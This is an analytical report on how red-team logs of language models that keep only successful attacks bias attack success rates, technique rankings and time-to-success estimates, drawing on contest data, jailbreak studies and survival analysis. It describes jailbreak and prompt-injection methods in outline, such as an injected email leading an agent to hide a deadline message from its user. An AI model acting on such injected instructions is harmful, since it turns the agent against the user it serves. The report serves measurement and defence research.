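# Selection effects in red-team logs that discard failed attempts

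## What a red-team log records and where attempts drop out

Red teaming means trying to make an AI system behave in ways its developer forbids, to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term from military war games, where a "red team" played the enemy, through computer security to AI development. The usual targets today are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and agents, which are language models with tools that let them send email, edit files or operate a web page.

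Two kinds of attack come up throughout this report. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act against its user.

An attempt is one attack tried once against one system, whatever its outcome. A submission is an attempt that the attacker sends for judging. The attack goal is the forbidden behaviour the attacker is trying to produce, and people usually make many attempts at the same goal. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the judge as a function that takes a request and a reply and returns 1 or 0. The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successes divided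 by a total. Reports of an ASR must state what the total counts, because it may be attempts, submissions, whole sessions or goals. The one-shot rate is the chance that a single attempt at a goal succeeds, and the best-of-K rate is the chance that at least one of K attempts does.

For each attempt, the red-teaming tool in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) stores the original prompt, the version altered by the attack technique, the target's reply and the judge's verdict. A full log has an entry like this for every attempt, and also records the order of the attempts, the system under attack and the attacker. A success-only dataset contains only the attacks that a judge judged successful.

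Reducing a full log to a success-only dataset is selection on the outcome, since whether a record is kept depends on how the attempt turned out. This changes the quantity that a success rate is supposed to measure. Other kinds of filtering are less troublesome. One of the practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed removed 100 copyright prompts from a standard test set because he disagreed with their labels. That narrows the subject, but the narrower subject can still be described afterwards.

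### Wald's aircraft

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions about all cases from those that passed a filter. The usual example is the American bomber of the Second World War, which Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, analyzed in eight technical memoranda around 1943. Writers often get this example wrong. *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (2020), for instance, says that researchers at the Center for Naval Analyses recommended reinforcement exactly where the returning planes had holes. The Center's role was to publish Wald's memoranda in 1980. Its notice for Wald (1980) adds that analysts had by then used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

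The mathematician Bill Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the scene in which Wald corrects the generals. Wald's memoranda give no advice about armour. There is better evidence for the core of the story. Casselman's postscript quotes Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis, who recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald saw why those counts were misleading. The famous picture of an aeroplane covered in red dots does not show real data. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced it to a web designer, Cameron Moll, who put made-up dots on the outline of a commercial aircraft around 2005.

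*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) includes a hypothetical example in which 400 planes set out and 359 return. Of those that return, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four, for a total of 202 hits. The fuselage took 78 of them and the engines 39. Wald compared each part's share of the hits with its share of the plane's surface. The engines make up 26.9% of the surface but have only 19.3% of the hits. If enemy fire falls evenly over the plane, some engine hits are missing because the planes that took them did not return. The raw hit counts would favor protecting the fuselage because they leave out those planes.

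To turn this into probabilities he needed q, the chance that a plane survives one hit. Assume q is the same for every hit. The planes that return with two hits are then a fraction q² of all the planes that took two hits, so dividing 29 by q² restores the original number, and likewise for the other groups. The restored numbers must add up to every plane that took any hit, which is 400 − 240 = 160:

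68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is about 0.85. Adjusting it for each part's missing hits gives a 39% chance that an engine hit brings the plane down, compared with 5% for a fuselage hit.

All of this depends on knowing that the fleet had 400 planes. Without that number, the equation has two unknowns, q and the size of the fleet. The same 359 returning planes could have come from a fleet of 359 in which no hit brought a plane down, or from a fleet of about 473 in which 30% of hits did. Statisticians call data truncated when the dropped cases leave no trace, not even a count. A dataset that records only successes, with no count of attempts, is therefore truncated.

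Censored data lose less information than truncated data, because each case is known to exist even if its outcome had not occurred when observation stopped. If a red-teamer gives up on a goal after 40 failed attempts, the record is censored, and the first success, if there is one, lies beyond attempt 40. Deleting that goal from the log truncates the data. Wald's lost planes fit neither definition neatly, since he knew how many there were but nothing about their damage, although under his assumptions the number was enough for his analysis.

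Wald gave the example of a plane with two areas, where every hit on the returning planes is in one of them. Even when the number of lost planes is known, this could mean either that the enemy never hits the other area or that every hit there is fatal. To tell which, he needed separate evidence of where shots land, from the spread of the guns or from test firing with dummy bullets. Red-team datasets that keep only successes have the same gap. If every recorded attack uses role-play, other methods may not work, or nobody may have tried them.

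### The Arena's filters

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI, published counts for each stage of its data, which is rare. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios for a prize pool of $40,000. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker controls the text of a single marketing message in the inbox and tries to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly every scenario, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action, and usually the agent's final reply also had to give no sign that anything was wrong.

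| What remains | Count | Share of chats | Who or what made the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats (attempts) | 271,588 | 100% | Organisers, removing duplicates |
| Submissions | 67,634 | 24.9% | The attacker, after seeing the reply |
| Successes | 8,648 | 3.2% | Automatic judges |
| Benchmark attacks | 2,679 | 1.0% | Curators, sampling successes |
| Attacks released to the public | 95 | 0.03% | The publisher |

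The contest organisers call each attempt a chat. Even the top row leaves out some chats, because they removed identical attacks on the same model and scenario. If a participant sent the same text twenty times to one model in one scenario, it counts as one attempt.

Attackers filtered out the most attempts. After seeing the agent's reply, they decided whether to ask for judging, and 203,954 times they did not. Most of those attempts presumably clearly failed. Some may have partly worked and been revised, and a few may have succeeded without the attacker noticing. The Arena kept these chats, but a contest or bug-bounty programme that stores only submissions would have lost three quarters of the attempts, with no record of how many there were.

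Submissions then went to automatic judges. A programmatic check looked for the harmful action, and a language model scored the visible reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7. Of the scenarios, 32 used both judges and nine used just one. Automatic judging is hard to avoid at this scale. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who had helped run a competition with more than 2 million chats, said it was infeasible even to hire people to read them. The Arena's judges rejected 87% of submissions, including some in which the agent had taken the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the language-model judge, which gives its overall success rate of 8.5%. So in nearly half the cases where this model did what the attacker wanted, the contest recorded a failure, because the reply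 gave the attack away or missed some other criterion. An engineer who wants to know when the agent can be turned against its user would want to see those cases.

Curators built the benchmark from successful attacks only, taking up to nine for each pair of model and scenario. If no attack succeeded for a pair, the benchmark includes nothing from it, however many people tried. Of the 2,679 attacks in the benchmark, 44 targeted Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, and 344 targeted Gemini 2.5 Pro.

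Safety considerations shaped the publisher's final cut. All 95 public attacks worked on Qwen, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), and none worked on any closed model, so the public set was selected for both success on one target and failure on others. There were good reasons to withhold the rest, and the organisers did share it privately. Each participating laboratory received the attack data on its own models and on the open-weight ones, while the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, received everything. But a researcher with only the public file has a non-random sample of roughly one in every 2,900 attempts.

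The attack success rate (ASR) depends on whether the 8,648 successes are divided by chats or by submissions. The ASR is 3.2% per chat and 12.8% per submission, because attackers discarded most of their failures before submitting. A log containing only the successes would give 100%. Dziemian and colleagues divide by chats, which is better for measuring how often an attempted attack works, though it counts every unsubmitted chat as a failure. Dividing by submissions measures how often an attack succeeds once the attacker thinks it worth submitting. The result also depends on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

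### Filtering by outcome in ordinary practice

The Arena is a well-funded contest with a platform that logged everything. Smaller projects lose failures earlier, often in a few lines of code that save a prompt if the judge marks it as a success and discard it otherwise. Nobody seems to have counted how common this is, but Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found examples when they interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. One participant, P19, used OpenAI's moderation service to pick out adversarial prompts from existing conversations, then kept only those whose replies Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged as harmful. Another, P22, ran a different classifier over chatbot replies to find the offensive ones, and counted the test cases that produced them as positive.

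A prompt could drop out of P19's dataset either because the model refused or because it complied and Llama Guard missed the harm. The finished dataset excludes both kinds of prompt and does not distinguish between them.

Two clear cases among 22 interviewees don't establish how often red teamers discard failed attempts. Fifteen of the interviewees were doctoral students, and only three of those who agreed to take part worked in industry, where much red teaming happens behind closed doors. The interviewers were also asking how people define harm and build datasets, so others may have discarded failures without mentioning it. Twenty of the 22 thought of red teaming as exploration, a search through an enormous space of possible prompts for the ones that work. People who see it this way may not store failed prompts because they regard them only as places where the search found nothing.

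### What the log is for

Whether discarding failed attempts is a mistake depends on what the log is for. It mostly isn't if the goal is to find flaws. One attack that reliably makes an agent leak a password is enough for an engineer to start on a repair, and the 300 failed attempts before it add little beyond some hints about where the defence held. Chouldechova and colleagues describe red teaming's traditional purpose as gathering qualitative information about vulnerabilities, and observe that people increasingly use the same exercises to produce numbers.

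Estimating a success rate requires the failed attempts, or at least a count of them, because they make up most of the denominator. It also requires some information about who was attacking and how hard they tried. In the Arena, the 50 most active participants produced about 88% of the activity, and everyone could choose which models and scenarios to attack. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their absolute rates as measures of security in real deployment.

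The effect of discarding failed attempts is harder to predict for training. Developers use red-team logs to build classifiers that detect attacks and to teach models to refuse, and these uses require different data. A deployed classifier will encounter clumsy attacks as well as clever ones, but a log of only successful attacks contains few clumsy ones. For refusal training, developers may mostly want the conversations in which the model went wrong, but if they keep only those, they lose the examples of the model resisting an attack.

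Research claims require the most from a log because they usually involve comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team whose new jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time, while an older one succeeds 40% of the time. These percentages correctly describe the attacks the team ran. Calling the new method better is also a claim about attacks nobody has run yet, and it holds only if both percentages measure the same thing. If one team divided its successes by everything it tried and another divided by only what it chose to submit, then on the Arena's figures, one method would look four times as effective as the other even if the two were identical.

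## Success rates, technique rankings and time to success when failures are missing

A team with a collection of successful attacks will often sort them by technique. If 78% of the attacks use technique A, it is tempting to call A the strongest. But 78% is the share of successes that used A, written P(A | success), where the bar means "given". A developer deciding which weakness to fix first usually wants P(success | A), the share of attempts with A that succeeded. Bayes' rule connects the two:

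P(A | success) = P(success | A) × P(A) / P(success)

Here P(A) is the share of all attempts that used A, and P(success) is the success rate over all attempts. A success-only dataset supplies the left side of the equation and nothing on the right. To compare two techniques, divide A's equation by B's, which removes P(success):

successes with A / successes with B = (success rate of A / success rate of B) × (attempts with A / attempts with B)

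Suppose red-teamers made 9,000 attempts with technique A, of which 180 worked, and 500 attempts with technique B, of which 50 worked. A's success rate is 2% and B's is 10%. A makes up 78% of the success-only dataset, although B works five times as often per attempt. The ratio of A's successes to B's is 3.6, which is the ratio of their success rates (0.2) times the ratio of their attempts (18). Someone who has only the successes can calculate the 3.6 but not the other two ratios. They would get the same 3.6 if the two techniques worked equally well and people tried A 3.6 times as often.

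Counts of successes rank techniques correctly if every technique got the same number of attempts, as when a program runs each one 1,000 times. Human attackers try some techniques more than others because they tend to reuse what worked before or what they have read about. A published list of successful attacks may lead them to try the top techniques even more.

### Rankings from logs that kept the failures

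*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) includes the failures from a red-teaming challenge, so we can compare the two rankings. The researchers gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small language model for Italian and English. The nine tasks included drawing out biased statements and getting the model to reveal a hidden word. Of the 1,364 dialogues, 185 succeeded. The researchers labelled each dialogue by hand with the families of technique it used. Most dialogues got several labels, so the rows below overlap.

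| Family of techniques | Dialogues | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Ready-made automatic triggers | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
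| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

The rows are in the order that a success-only log would give. Impersonation and fiction come first, with 51% of the dialogues and 57% of the successes. Data poisoning, which here means planting false premises in the conversation or escalating it gradually, comes fifth but has the highest success rate of the seven named families. The automatic triggers are strings that other researchers had found by computer search and that students were allowed to paste in. They had an even higher success rate but account for only 12 successes.

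Data poisoning had a success rate of 17.2% and impersonation 15.1%, but these data don't establish that data poisoning works better. The gap is smaller than its standard error, which is about three percentage points even if the overlap between labels is ignored. Impersonation has three times as many successes as data poisoning, but the number of successes is a poor measure of a technique's strength. Conflicting goals had the second-most successes, yet its success rate was slightly below the 13.6% average for all dialogues.

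In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, with an average of about four strategies per attempt. Planting fake reasoning steps for the agent to follow had the highest success rate, 4.3% of 13,878 attempts. The most popular strategy, arguing that the harmful action had a legitimate reason, succeeded in 3.5% of 138,511 attempts. That is roughly 600 successes with fake reasoning and 4,800 with a justification, so the weaker strategy would appear eight times as often in a log of successes alone.

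Of the 27 strategies, 24 had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. The number of attempts per strategy varied far more, from about 1,200 to nearly 140,000, so a strategy's share of the successes mostly reflects how often it was tried.

Scale AI, a company, released the dataset *Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks* (MHJ) in 2024 with counts of the tactics used in successful attacks, but not of how often attackers tried each tactic. The accompanying paper, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues), reports that 111 of the 211 successes against one defence, DERTA, came from direct requests, which simply ask for the forbidden thing. It concludes that direct requests and a few other tactics are effective against all four defences tested. The counts show that each of these tactics worked some of the time, but not what share of attempts with each one succeeded.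 The order of attempts may matter too. If attackers tend to ask directly first and stop when it works, direct requests will account for the successes on all the easy goals, and the other tactics will be tried only on the hard ones.

Even when every attempt is recorded, a technique's success rate partly reflects where people used it. Arena participants chose their own targets, so a strategy that was popular against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, would look good for that reason alone. One task in the Sapienza challenge, getting around an arbitrary restriction, had a 48% success rate, and Giarrusso and colleagues say it skewed their overall results. Comparing techniques on the same goal and the same target removes much of this problem. Dziemian and colleagues also note that some participants made many attempts with a single strategy. Thousands of attempts may therefore reflect the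 skill of a handful of people, so an uncertainty estimate based on the number of attempts would be too small.

### One attempt or many

A one-shot rate and a best-of-K rate can differ enormously for the same attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and at least one succeeds with probability

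1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the best-of-K rate is 18% for K = 10, 64% for K = 50 and 98% for K = 200. A report that gives 64% without stating K could therefore describe an attack that succeeds on most attempts or one that fails on nearly all of them.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues had reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an established attack that adds an optimised string of text to the request. Generation Exploitation changes the model's decoding settings, which control how randomly it chooses its next word. For each request, it drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG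 got one reply per request. Even if each reply had only a 1% chance of success, 392 of them would include at least one success 98% of the time, so the comparison can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries as well, using the strings it produces on the way to its final one.

They then tested how much the decoding settings mattered. They drew 49 replies from the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat for each of 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 settings. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random.

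The success rate over 49 tries can rise while the one-shot rate stays flat. Suppose there are 100 requests and two settings. Under the first setting, the model always complies with 20 requests and never with the other 80. Under the second, it complies with every request 20% of the time. The one-shot rate is 20% in both cases, but after 49 tries the first setting still gives 20%, while the second gives almost 100%. The real data were less extreme but moved in this direction. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests and raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and these small chances add up over 49 tries.

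Chouldechova and colleagues also reran the baseline from Chu and colleagues' large evaluation of 17 jailbreaks. Each jailbreak had about 50 tries per request, but the baseline, the harmful request with no jailbreak, had only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, Chu and colleagues reported success rates of 31% for the baseline, 88% for the best jailbreak and below 60% for most of the others. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times at a very random setting, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the results are not strictly comparable, though they expected the two judges to mostly agree. Much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may have come from the 50 tries.

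They ran these experiments themselves because the original studies' logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse. Anyone could have computed both rates from a log of every reply and its verdict.

### When some goals are harder than others

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^K applies to one goal. Putting the average one-shot rate for many goals into it gives too high an answer, because extra attempts are wasted on goals that have already fallen and may do little against the hardest ones. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by letting each goal have its own p. They assume that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the best-of-N rate is then approximately

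1 − C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many goals have a success chance close to zero, so the rate climbs slowly.

In one of their simulations, α is 0.4 and β is 4, which gives an average one-shot success rate of 9%. If every goal had that same 9% chance, 50 attempts at each would break 99% of them. Under the beta distribution, 50 attempts at each break only about 66%, and 1,000 attempts about 89%.

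Two attacks can switch rank as attempts accumulate, because the spread of p matters as well as its average. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly changes a request's text was behind ADV-LLM at one attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. A ranking of attacks therefore needs to include the number of attempts it is based on.

The method can also save a lot of computing. From 100 attempts per goal, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for what appears to be the same test.) But the calculation needs the number of successes and failures for each goal. A success-only log lacks the failures, and it omits goals with no successes, which are the most informative about α.

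*Escaping Alignment* (2026) casts some doubt on extrapolating much further. In its experiments on medium-sized open-weight models, success did not follow a fixed power law such as N^(−α), and at large N the curve depended on the hardest prompts in the test set. This makes sense for any finite set. If each attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially, so eventually only a few hard prompts remain unbroken. The far end of a best-of-N curve therefore depends on those few prompts, and leaving out the ones that never broke would change it the most.

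### Stopping at the first success

Most red-teamers stop working on a goal once they achieve it, which makes the success rate easy to miscalculate. Suppose someone estimates each goal's success rate as 1/N, where N is the number of attempts it took, and then averages over the goals. A goal that took 50 attempts counts as 2%, and one that took a single attempt counts as 100%.

If every attempt has the same chance p, the probability that the first success comes on attempt n is p(1 − p)^(n−1). The average of 1/N is the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1)/n over all n, which works out to

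p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

For p = 2% this is 8%, four times the true rate. Two per cent of goals are achieved on the first attempt, and each counts as 1, so together they contribute 0.02 to the average. That already equals the true rate, so every goal that took longer pushes the average above it.

Dividing total successes by total attempts avoids this distortion in large samples. With 20 goals at p = 2%, the expected result is about 2.1%, and the error shrinks as the number of goals grows. If the goals differ in difficulty, though, this ratio gives more weight to the hard ones, because they take more attempts. For example, if one goal has a 10% chance of success per attempt and another has 1%, their average one-shot rate is 5.5%. Over many repetitions they take 10 and 100 attempts on average, so total successes over total attempts comes to 2/110, or 1.8%. That figure is correct for the attempts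 in the log, but it underestimates the average success rate of a single try at each goal.

Attackers also give up on some goals. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and attackers abandon a goal after 40 failures. They achieve about 55% of goals, after 18 attempts on average. If the team deletes the abandoned goals and divides successes by attempts for the rest, it gets 5.6%, nearly three times the true rate. If it keeps the abandoned goals, with their 40 failures each, it gets 2%.

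Even a goal with no successes gives an upper limit on its one-shot success rate, and deleting the goal loses that limit. If the true rate were above about 7%, 40 attempts would all fail less than 5% of the time.

### Average times in the MHJ study

The same problem arises when people measure effort in minutes. The MHJ study is old for this field, and the four defences it tested were built on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. It is still useful because Li and colleagues published success rates and times side by side.

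Experienced red-teamers hired for the study tried to elicit 240 forbidden behaviours from HarmBench, a standard test set. Each attacker had at most 30 minutes per behaviour and unlimited turns with the model. If the first attacker only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. A success needed approval from both a human reviewer and GPT-4o. The average times cover successful attacks only.

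| Defence | ASR | Reported mean time, successes only | Mean among successes, constant-rate model | Mean for all goals, constant-rate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 13.9 min | 13 min | 41 min |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 16.5 min | 12 min | 25 min |
| LAT | 75.4% | 17.3 min | 12 min | 21 min |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 12.6 min | 10 min | 14 min |

Li and colleagues noticed that the reported times did not track the success rates. RR was by far the hardest defence to break, yet successful attacks on it were quicker than those on CYGNET or LAT.

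The 30-minute limit can explain much of this. Attacks that would have taken longer never enter the average, so the average for a strong defence covers only the fastest attacks against it. The last two columns of the table show the size of the effect if an attacker has the same chance of success in every minute. If that rate is λ per minute, the share of goals achieved within 30 minutes is 1 − e^(−30λ). Setting this equal to RR's 51.7% gives a λ of about 0.024, so the average time to success with no limit would be 1/λ, or 41 minutes. The average among attacks that succeed within 30 minutes is only 13 minutes. For DERTA the two averages are 14 and 10 minutes, so the limit almost removes a threefold difference between the defences.

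This calculation is only illustrative. Some goals had two or three attackers and so got more than 30 minutes in total, which would make the true averages longer. The assumption of a constant success rate is also wrong for at least two of the defences, CYGNET and LAT. It implies that the average time among successes cannot exceed 15 minutes, half the limit, for any defence, but the reported times for these two are longer. Attackers were probably less likely to succeed in the first few minutes, since about 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one conversational turn.

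The gap is starker in a smaller experiment from the same study. Li and colleagues tested a model on 43 biosecurity questions after it had been through machine unlearning, a process meant to remove hazardous knowledge. The red-teamers had no time limit per question and worked for 240 hours in total. They succeeded on 22 questions (51.2%), and the average successful submission took 20.5 minutes, or about seven and a half hours for all 22. Dividing the full 240 hours by 22 gives about 11 hours per success. Some of that time may have gone on background reading, because the red-teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity. Even so, 11 hours per success is a much better estimate for planning a similar exercise than 20 minutes.

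### Survival analysis

Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Survival analysis lets them use these censored cases without guessing when each patient will die.

The most common method is the Kaplan-Meier estimator. Take ten goals, with one attacker working on each for up to 30 minutes. One goal falls at minute 5, two at minute 10 and one at minute 20. Two attackers have to leave early for unrelated reasons, at minutes 8 and 15. The other four goals are still standing at minute 30. The estimator goes through the successes in order, and at each one asks what fraction of the goals still under attack survived:

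1. At minute 5, ten goals are under attack and one falls. The estimated share still standing is 9/10, or 90%.
2. One attacker leaves at minute 8, so eight goals are under attack at minute 10. Two fall and six survive. The share still standing is 90% × 6/8, or 67.5%.
3. Another attacker leaves at minute 15, so five goals are under attack at minute 20. One falls and four survive. The share still standing is 67.5% × 4/5, or 54%.

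Red-teamers would achieve an estimated 46% of goals within 30 minutes. Counting the two interrupted goals as failures would give 40%, and deleting them would give 50%. The estimator includes each interrupted goal only for the time someone spent working on it.

The curve also gives a better average time. The area under it up to minute 30 is the average time a goal goes unachieved within the 30-minute window, which is about 22 minutes here, compared with an average of 11 minutes among the four successes.

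If every attacker works for exactly 30 minutes, as in a single round of the MHJ procedure, the estimate at minute 30 is the ordinary success rate. The curve is still useful because it shows when the successes came. It often flattens over time, which can happen even if no attacker gets tired, because attackers achieve the easy goals early and the hard ones remain.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to AI agents. Its automated attacker, STING, tries to get an agent to carry out a harmful task over several turns. The study used 44 tasks, each worded four ways, for a total of 176 cases. STING tried up to ten strategies per case and stopped at the first success, and the study treated cases where all ten failed as censored. All ten failed in about 70% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 15% against Qwen3-Next, the weakest of the five models.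 A log of only successes would omit most of the Claude cases.

Talokar and colleagues summarised each curve in one number by adding up the share of cases broken after one strategy, after two, and so on up to ten. Suppose two agents are each broken in half of the cases by the tenth strategy. The score is 5 if an agent is broken in all of those cases by the first strategy, and 0.5 if it is broken in all of them by the tenth. Both agents have the same final success rate, but breaking the first takes far fewer strategies.

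They also compared languages by hazard, which is the chance that the next strategy succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. Their model compares languages within the same task, so a language doesn't look dangerous just because it was paired with easy tasks. The same approach could be used to compare attack techniques. For Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times the hazard in English. For Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard in Urdu was between 1.18 and 2.08 times the hazard in English. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. In five of the 18 comparisons, the interval excluded equality with English, whereas chance would produce about one such result, but some of the five hazards were higher than in English and others were lower.

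Survival analysis can still have survivorship bias. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied nine language models that had answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight follow-up messages pressing them to change the answer. They measured the time to the first wrong answer. They found that a sudden change in what the user was saying raised the risk of a wrong answer, while the total amount of change so far appeared to lower it. They suggest that the language models adapt. But the total can only grow during a conversation, so conversations that survive longer will tend to have larger totals even if the changes have no protective effect. One of their survival models compares conversations at the same turn, which guards against the simplest form of this bias. Another uses a single summary for each conversation and seems more vulnerable to it.

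When failures are rare, almost every case may be censored. If a prompt produces an unsafe reply once in a million tries, ten tries will almost certainly produce none. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates a lower bound on the number of replies before an unsafe one, rather than estimating the average. A new prompt should get through that many replies safely with, for example, 90% probability. If every reply has the same independent chance p of being unsafe, the average wait is 1/p. The guarantee also covers cases where the chance changes from one reply to the next, as it does when an attacker learns from each refusal.

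The guarantee requires setting the number of tries for each prompt before seeing any replies. The Kaplan-Meier estimator makes a similar assumption, that the reason for stopping is unrelated to how close the attacker was to succeeding. Software can easily follow that rule. Human red-teamers often quit because a goal looks hopeless, and then the goals they abandon are harder than the ones they continue with. The estimator treats both groups as equally hard, so it makes the system look weaker than it is. In the ten-goal example, if the attackers who left at minutes 8 and 15 had given up because they were making no progress, the true figure could be closer to 40% than to 46%.

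## False and lucky successes among the attempts that are kept

Judges make mistakes, so some attempts in a success-only dataset never worked. Others worked by luck and would usually fail if someone ran them again. Both problems are hard to detect without the failed attempts.

### How a filter concentrates a judge's mistakes

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, so it takes two numbers to describe its accuracy. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes. If a is the true success rate, the rate measured with this judge will on average be

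expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The first term is the real successes and the second is the failures that the judge let through. A dataset of the judge's successes contains both. The share that is real is the dataset's precision:

precision = TPR × a / (TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a))

When a is small, nearly all attempts are failures, so even a low FPR can produce more false successes than there are real ones. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a red-teaming tool that reported many successful jailbreaks. When they read the replies, they found that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. They estimate that the pattern-matching judges in most such tools have a TPR of roughly 90% and an FPR of roughly 30%. Suppose 5% of attempts really succeed. Out of 1,000 attempts, such a judge keeps 45 of the 50 real successes and 285 of the 950 failures. The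 measured ASR is 33%, and only 14% of the kept attempts are real successes.

Someone with a full log can correct the ASR by solving the first formula for a:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this is (0.33 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 5%, the true rate. The correction requires the ASR over all attempts and a hand-checked sample that includes failures, which is used to estimate the two error rates. A success-only dataset has neither. Its users can still read the kept attempts and remove the false successes, but they cannot recover the real successes that the judge missed.

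Those missed successes may include serious ones. Noumi and colleagues found that PyRIT, a widely used red-teaming tool, recorded attempts as failures when its judge could not evaluate them, for example because the call returned an error or the provider blocked the reply. They argue that providers are more likely to block a reply when an attack is working, which would make the target look safer than it is. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

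The judge's error rates can also differ between the systems under attack. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers each break 50% of the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. On one system, the judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed attacks as successes. On the other, these rates are 76% and 16%. The measured attack success rates are therefore 60% and 46%, so the second system looks safer only because the judge's error rates differ. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models.

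### Eight judges on the same replies

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The team then used GCG to attack Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct with the 520 requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, and ran eight automatic judges from this literature on the same replies. The first author read all 1,040 replies and labelled 48 as successes.

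From the published counts of misses and false alarms, we can work out what each judge's success-only dataset would contain:

| Judge | Real successes kept | False successes kept | Precision | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 39 | 8 | 83% | 9 |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 82% | 21 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 38 | 12 | 76% | 10 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 69% | 3 |
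| GPT-4o, score, no criteria | 32 | 16 | 67% | 16 |
| GPT-4o, score, with criteria | 41 | 24 | 63% | 7 |
| Refusal-phrase matching | 41 | 27 | 60% | 7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 22% | 35 |

Llama Guard 3 matched the annotator's label on 98% of the replies, yet 31% of the attempts it kept as successes were failures. Its false positive rate was only 2%, but that rate applied to 992 failures. OpenAI Moderation matched the annotator's label on 92% of the replies, while marking every reply as a failure would have matched on 95%.

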